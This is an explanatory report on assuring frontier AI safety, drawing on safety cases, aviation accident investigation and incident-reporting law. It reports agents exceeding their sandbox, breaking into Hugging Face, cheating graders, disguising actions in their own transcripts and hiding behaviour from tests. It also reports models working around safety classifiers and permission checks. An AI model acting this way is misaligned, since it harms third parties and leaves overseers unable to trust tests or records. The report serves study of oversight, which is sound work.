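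A monitor for the runway system is harder to write. A simple program could reject an estimate that puts the aircraft five metres to the left of where it was a tenth of a second earlier, since no aircraft moves sideways that fast. It could not catch a steady error of five metres without knowing where the runway is, and finding the runway is the task that needed a neural network. Many airports have a radio beam that marks the runway's centre line, and a conventional program could compare the network's estimate with that. But the network is most valuable at airports without a beam, where the monitor has nothing to compare the estimate with.

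Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a perception system may have to use AI, provided that it differs from the system it checks. They expect the same for systems built around language models, although ordinary software can check some of those outputs. For instance, a program can easily confirm that a proposed timetable has no clashes, even if the timetable was difficult to find, but it cannot easily confirm that a medical summary has left out nothing important.

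One proposed requirement is that AI-based checkers be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Meeting it involves measuring a learned checker's reliability and showing that it does not fail on the same inputs as the system it monitors. Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers is a reason to doubt that training the two differently is enough to prevent shared failures. Where the checker can be simple, the case for safe use is strong, and developers should build the check whether or not they also try to improve the model. Where the checker has to be another network, engineers still need a way to assure a learned model, which is the problem the approach was supposed to avoid.

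## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Engineers can build checks around a learned component more easily when they know what the whole system is for. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually do not know, because customers will use one model for thousands of purposes. They have to argue that the model itself, with any protections they add, is safe enough to release. Some now call this argument a safety case, as engineers do in other industries.

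### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The North Sea oil industry adopted them after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, killing 167 people. Regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore installations.

Under a safety case approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator explains how it will meet that goal. A conventional rule might state how thick a fire wall must be, whereas a safety case lists what could start a fire, what the operator has done about each cause, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

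Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. Each link needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The operator is supposed to start the case when design starts and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that they had missed the danger from the hot pipe and left about 40% of the hazards on their list open. They had assumed that the aircraft was "safe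 anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case already believed the aircraft was safe and wrote that belief down, much as Shuttle managers treated past landings as proof of safety. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong, but the ministry rejected the idea. His findings suggest asking of any safety case what evidence would have led its writers to the opposite conclusion.

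### Arguing from inability and from safeguards

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it lacks the dangerous capability in question, which safety researchers call an argument from inability. If a developer cannot show inability, it can argue from safeguards, claiming that the protections around the model will prevent harm even if the model is capable of it.

Developers use capability thresholds to decide which argument they need. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the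 development of new weapons.

These thresholds resemble the severity grades in aviation, but an aircraft failure graded catastrophic may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Reaching a capability threshold requires the developer to add safeguards, but the threshold does not include a corresponding limit on how often they may fail.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) contains both kinds of argument. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1. On a set of virology questions, for example, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards at this level. Classifiers screen conversations as they happen, and only vetted users can have the restrictions relaxed. The company also pays outsiders to report weaknesses and guards the model against theft. Most customers get the same model under the name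 Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks more requests. Anthropic judges the remaining risk to be low but not negligible.

An argument from safeguards has to allow for people who keep trying. Suppose that a classifier misses a dangerous request only once in 100 attempts. Someone who rewords the request 300 times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so the classifier protects little unless the developer also notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. The layers can also fail together. If thieves copied the model's weights and ran it on their own computers, they would escape the classifiers, the vetting and the account closures at once. This would be a common-cause failure, and it makes protection against theft more important than any other single layer.

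Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping harmless work. Fable 5 still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the older ones, which may be right, since a more accurate classifier can block fewer requests and still catch as many harmful ones. But a safety case written for the stricter classifier does not cover the looser one until someone has repeated the tests on the looser one.

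### Mythos 5.1 and the higher threshold

For CB-2, Anthropic argues from inability, claiming that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading specialist. Governments have some power over such releases, but Anthropic made this finding itself. Its staff and outside partners collected several kinds of evidence, and not all of it supports the claim.

| Evidence | Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
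| Biology experts planned an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time | For |
| Three chemistry experts did the same | Two put it level with a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 | For, though the experts disagreed widely |
| Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent | Plans only marginally feasible | For |
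| Teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease | Generalists came close to matching specialists | Against |
| The model analysed and designed RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Against |
| The model predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble | Better than standard specialist software | Against |

No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for help that only a world-leading expert could provide. Anthropic gives most weight to the reviewers' accounts of how the model fails. The model rarely had a new idea, and it tended to return to the same design however the experts prompted it. It built on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users with enough expertise caught these errors, but others carried them forward. Anthropic's argument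 is sensible, because a model is a poor substitute for an expert if only an expert can find its mistakes.

The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the claim. It tested, over 16 hours, whether generalists with a model could match world-leading specialists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this exercise. One can still defend the claim, because only five teams took part, a plan on paper leaves out the laboratory work, and the specialists may not have been among the world's best. But these arguments discount the result that the exercise was designed to give if the model was dangerous.

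The tests may also have understated what the model can do. Red-teamers, the experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, generally used an earlier version that had its tendency to refuse removed. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in this version than in the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. In the RNA task, the model had two hours and a million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Its scores improved on every measure when testers gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and reports of earlier attempts, and a well-funded group could give it more of all three.

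The main gap is that Anthropic has not stated what result would have put the model over the threshold, whereas a drug company must name its primary endpoint before a trial. Anthropic did set benchmarks for the two automated tests that bear on CB-2. The model passed the lower of two benchmarks on the RNA task and the only one on the virus-shell task, but the company treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic, which wants to release the model, makes the final decision through an overall judgement. In June 2026, it described the same finding for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised definition of the higher threshold among the recent changes to its policy.

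Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Anthropic again found it below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews such documents closely, quotes the results of a new planning exercise. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He expects some future model to overcome these weaknesses suddenly, and doubts that this method would give warning.

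Numerical thresholds can also be disputed. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research depends partly on whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and the company says that it has not. Mowshowitz objects that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also require tests that the model fails, and Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

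### A trial with 153 novices

Most of this evidence consists of scores and expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) instead measured what people could do in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted a core set of biology tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The preregistered primary endpoint was completing the core set.

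In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed it, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the task with the largest gap, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

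The trial borrowed a good deal from medicine, including randomisation, a comparison group, an endpoint fixed in advance, and assessors who did not know which group a participant was in. The participants themselves did know, so those with AI may have felt more confident or become less careful. Its greater weakness is its size. Only nine people in both groups together completed the core set. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need, by the formula for drug trials,

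(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 425

people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

A safety case uses a trial of AI assistance in the opposite way from a drug application. A drug company needs to find an effect and usually fails to win approval if its trial is too small, whereas an AI developer hopes to find no effect, so a small trial works in its favour. Medicine addresses this problem when a company wants to show that its drug is no worse than an existing one. Before the trial, the company must choose the largest difference it would accept, and it must then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A trial of AI assistance could do the same, and the interval would then have to exclude a dangerous increase.

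The result is also going out of date. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND of participants' conversations in a 2025 study by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial. The models often gave wrong advice. This suggests that wrong advice held the novices back as well as their lack of hands-on skill, and better models can give more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on lack of laboratory experience as a defence because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial's results appeared eight months after it began in June 2025, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in about five months, from June to November 2026. Even if a trial on this scale is reliable, most users may have replaced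 the model it tested by the time the results appear.

### What ten thousand clean tests allow

Suppose that a developer puts 10,000 dangerous requests to a model and gets no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003

If customers then made a billion requests of the same kind, the model could fail up to

1,000,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300,000

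times. This is the most that the tests leave plausible, and the true number may be zero. But the tests give no reason to prefer zero to 100,000. Most ordinary requests are harmless, so a billion dangerous ones would take a long time to accumulate, but small rates still add up. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in order to finish a task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which in a billion outputs would allow for nearly 100,000.

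A billion tests are feasible for software but not for aircraft, though judging a billion answers is expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small models. The most successful method searched for the inputs most likely to cause the failure, then corrected for using them more often than customers would. If testers use a risky kind of question 1,000 times as often as customers do, they divide the failures it causes by 1,000. The method beat plain random testing, but it requires a precise description of what customers will ask.

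In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the riskiest test questions to predict risk after release. A language model picks each word according to probabilities that its developer can read, so a tester can estimate how likely a question is to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gives that answer in testing. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in questions. If the pattern holds, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in ten chance. The 1,000 tests would probably have produced no harmful answers, but the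 developer would know to expect some soon after release.

Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. At that ratio, 10,000 tests can support forecasts for ten million uses, which is a hundredth of a billion. The approach also assumes that the questions tested resemble the ones people will ask, so it cannot allow for attackers who invent a new kind of question. It works only if the danger grows smoothly. A model that behaved badly only after one particular phrase would show no trend until someone typed the phrase. Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action very rarely, because a model that deliberately misbehaved once in 100,000 times would pass most evaluations.

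### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, a language model often has clues that it is being tested. The test may mention a company that does not exist, for example, or offer an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

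By late 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested had become a practical problem for developers. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The comparison includes only suspicion that a model puts into words, so it may miss some cases.

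Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.01%. The developer would report a tenfold improvement even though the model behaves no better with its customers.

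Anthropic recently ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of that fall could be because Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. But Opus 5.5 did so in only 3.3% of scenarios while voicing suspicion less often, so better training probably explains most of the fall.

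The problem is most serious for arguments that a model could cause great harm but has no tendency to do so. Anthropic's risk report makes this argument in eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that severe and widespread misalignment, meaning aims that the company did not intend and has not noticed, is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, each arguing against a possibility that Anthropic rates as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These four rest on experience with earlier models, experiments that tried to produce misalignment on purpose, the training process, and tests of the model itself.

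Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 625 times. But if models behave well whenever they suspect a test, they could mislead the assessors of both the earlier versions and the current one. Multiplying the probabilities would then overstate the protection, as it would for flight computers that run the same program. Among the limitations of its argument, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

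The best response is to use evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. Anthropic monitors its models during training and in its employees' daily work, and examines their internal activity. Like the surveillance of drugs after approval, monitoring real use can find a harm only after someone has been exposed to it.

### What safety engineers find missing

Researchers began adapting the safety case to AI in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since published sketches of cases based on a model's inability to cause harm and on controlling an untrusted model. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out most of the method. They argue that researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished product. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because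 engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and its makers do not treat it as safe just because test aircraft did not crash.

A full safety case for a weapons risk would start with what goes into the training data, then cover training the model to refuse, the filters around it, and monitoring until the developer withdraws the model. At each stage, the developer would record the remaining risk and who has agreed to accept it. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) in tests from over 10% to under 1%, but someone would still have to accept the risk that remains.

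They also found a published sketch that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. This gap matters because a model may fail a set of hacking tests if it is incapable, if the testers prompted it badly, or if it held back.

A developer could reply that an aircraft maker can point to design decisions because it knows what each one does. Nobody can yet predict from the training data what a model will be able to do, so AI developers have to rely more on tests of the finished model. This is a fair reason to rely on testing, but not to leave out the earlier stages. The York researchers' example case links two hazards, deception and weapons, to evidence from published research. It illustrates a better structure but does not show that today's evidence is strong enough to support such a case.

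Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national safety frameworks in late 2024 and criticised them for focusing narrowly on malicious users and hypothetical future systems without explaining how those dangers were chosen over others. Ordinary errors can also become intolerable when a billion people are exposed to them. None of the frameworks mentioned independent guards or backups. They relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming, and on further training of the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

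Practice has changed since then. The classifiers around Fable are separate from the model and work much like guards, although they too learned their task from examples. Concentrating on catastrophic misuse is also defensible for a company with limited staff, because customers who build products on the model cannot prevent it. The objection about how companies choose which hazards to consider still seems right. Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers' frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

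Mylius tried such a method on an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's secret code to outsiders. The analyst takes each action meant to keep the system safe and considers what would happen if nobody took it, if it caused harm itself, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. The dangers this exposed included that staff might shut the agent down too late after an attempted theft, and that the agent might save notes in ordinary files, so that erasing its memory would not make it forget. Both are plausible, and a workshop could overlook them. Two engineers at Google, working part-time for five months, used the same method to find defects that would probably have caused at least four major service failures. However, the method does not guarantee a complete list of dangers, and the hazards it starts from still come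 from people's judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to look for reasons their own case might be wrong. They recommend writing doubts into the argument, answering each or openly accepting it as a remaining risk, and sometimes commissioning a counter-case that argues the opposite. A counter-case for Mythos 5.1 would cite the generalists who nearly matched the specialists, the RNA scores, and the weaker version that the red-teamers used. Anthropic would then need to explain why none of the three matters. Its card discusses each of them, which is more than the Nimrod safety case did for many of its open hazards, but nobody had the job of arguing the other side.

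### Whether strong cases will come in time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence if very capable systems arrive soon. As Mylius summarises the argument, companies would have to secure their models against theft and rule out scheming, and both are too hard in the time available. Greenblatt also worries that writing safety cases makes people reason worse. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. He would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

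Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint describes a badly made one. The Nimrod's safety case weakens this reply. It came from an experienced manufacturer in a country that had used the method for decades, yet still went wrong in the way Greenblatt fears. Mylius replies more modestly that a company releasing a model without a strong case would still understand the risks better if it had analysed the hazards systematically.

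Greenblatt appears to be right so far on the main point. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, so the usual method of multiplying probability by severity gives no usable answer. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but someone must then decide when further precautions would cost too much. A nuclear operator makes that case to a regulator, whereas for CB-2 the company both made the case and accepted it.

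A weaker case can still be useful if its authors state how confident they are, as Anthropic did when it called some of its own evidence inconclusive. It also needs readers with enough time to challenge it, and that time may be short. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after the date on the card for Mythos 5.1.

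## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: investigating an AI incident

AI developers can also learn from past failures, as aircraft makers learn from crashes. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the test but intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Hundreds of them got online, exchanged messages and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

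Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI, the agents had obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, after an alert led it to agents inside its research computers.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and on 29 July it agreed terms with OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. METR published its *Brief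 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has criticized safety cases, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything not already public, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

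The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Suppose the average was only one million, or about 750,000 words. The total would be

1,300 × 750,000 ≈ 975 million words

which would take one person about 65,000 hours to read. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what it could by hand. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. Nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

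METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but went ahead because the work might help the other agents.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and less to steal answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer found improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier for full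 marks.

METR could not establish how this behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so nobody could run it again. The agreed terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's response to it.

The evidence had weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agents had disguised in their own records. All the disguised actions METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out a better forgery that it had missed. To check for missing material, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

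In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI assistants' analysis "very credulous" because they tended to adopt the reasoning of the agents they were reading about. The counts of agents are therefore more reliable than the account of their motives, which depends on written reasoning that another model selected and summarised.

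METR also admits that its worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation will face the same pressure.

### What OpenAI knew before July

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders of the repair did not understand what the internal team had seen in May, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

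Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. They resemble the fragments of information about MCAS that reached separate groups at the FAA.

OpenAI gives four causes: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, which is good evidence that impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour.

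The company called the incident a "warning shot". It delayed some training runs, tightened the isolation of its tests and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning.

### How aviation investigates a crash

Aviation built its system for investigating accidents over decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules that member states follow. Under these rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. This is because pilots, mechanics and engineers often know what went wrong, and they are more likely to tell someone who is not trying to punish them.

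In the United States the NTSB does this work. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, because the department includes the FAA, which the board often has to criticise. The NTSB can take control of wreckage and compel people to hand over documents and testify. It lets the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts, since they know the aircraft best, but it writes the analysis itself.

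Airliners carry two protected recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, but these can also lose evidence. After the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the voice recorder kept running and overwrote the audio of the event because it held only two hours. Congress has since required 25 hours.

The NTSB publishes its reports and recommendations. It cannot order anyone to follow them, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, and the board publicly records whether each recommendation has led to action.

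Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, after pilots were reluctant to report to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

The best evidence that this helps comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions study accident data and agree on remedies. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Part of that fall would have happened without the team, because of newer aircraft and better cockpit warnings, though the team promoted some of those warnings. For almost 16 years after February 2009, no crash of a US passenger airliner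 killed more than one person.

### Reports that nobody acted on

That run ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter hit PSA Airlines flight 5342 near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB later counted 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about two a month, when a helicopter and an airliner had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the airport. Airlines made about 944,000 takeoffs and landings there in that period.

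Anyone counting only collisions would have seen a perfect record. By the rule of three, that record rules out only a collision rate above

3 ÷ 944,000 ≈ 1 in 315,000

At about 290,000 takeoffs and landings a year, it was consistent with nearly one collision a year. The near misses were a warning, and the FAA had data on them. According to Shepardson (2026), *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport and for failing to review that data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters.

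The board had also been recommending since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to show pilots the traffic around them, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). After the collision it issued 50 more recommendations. A Senate bill requiring the equipment fell one vote short in the House, which passed a different bill in April 2026, and the two chambers had not agreed by late July. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supports making the recommendations binding and told senators that Congress could simply require the agencies to adopt them (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026).

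Both the FAA and OpenAI had the decisive information before their respective disasters. An independent board with the power to demand the records established this about the FAA and listed what had to change, but no such board did so for OpenAI.

### What AI has in place of each part

The agents' transcripts served as an early form of flight recorder. They showed METR the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, which is more than a crash investigator gets from a cockpit. But the agents tried to rewrite this record, which an airliner cannot do to its own recorder. Developers also decide for themselves what to log, how long to keep it and who may see it. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it got the larger set only after reporting that the first was incomplete.

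No standing investigator of AI incidents can compel a company to cooperate. Some developers have since offered outside evaluators staff-level access, but this also depends on the company's consent. Two bills in Congress would create a federal board. Under Senator Edward Markey's bill, the board would have subpoena power, publish reports and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

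Legal duties to report are further along, but they fit the July incident badly.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Coverage of the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | None, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Unclear |
| European Union, AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under a voluntary code | Doubtful for an unreleased model |
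| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | Probably none |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, according to the law firm O’Melveny, and nobody was hurt in July. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exception as covering OpenAI's test.

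That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. On the other hand, the tampering METR saw was meant to fool an automatic grader, not people, so it may not count as deceiving the developer. A deputy director of the state's emergency services office told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The federal bill has a similar gap, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Exempting tests makes sense when the danger stays inside them, because developers would otherwise have to report every successful red-team exercise. That reason no longer applies once agents reach someone else's computers. Lawmakers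 could close the gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised effect outside the test.

New York's final law aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may have the same problem. However, California does cover models before release in another way, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The summaries don't go to the public, which will get only a yearly anonymised report on incidents, starting in 2027.

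All these duties depend on someone inside the company speaking up, much as drug regulators depend on doctors to report side effects. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of employees covered. An engineer on another team who noticed strange messages between agents might not be protected. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its law (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

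Whistleblower laws protect employees who accuse their employer, whereas pilots who report to NASA are often admitting their own mistakes. AI has no system like NASA's for researchers who set up a test carelessly and want others to know how it went wrong.

### A lawsuit over the same event

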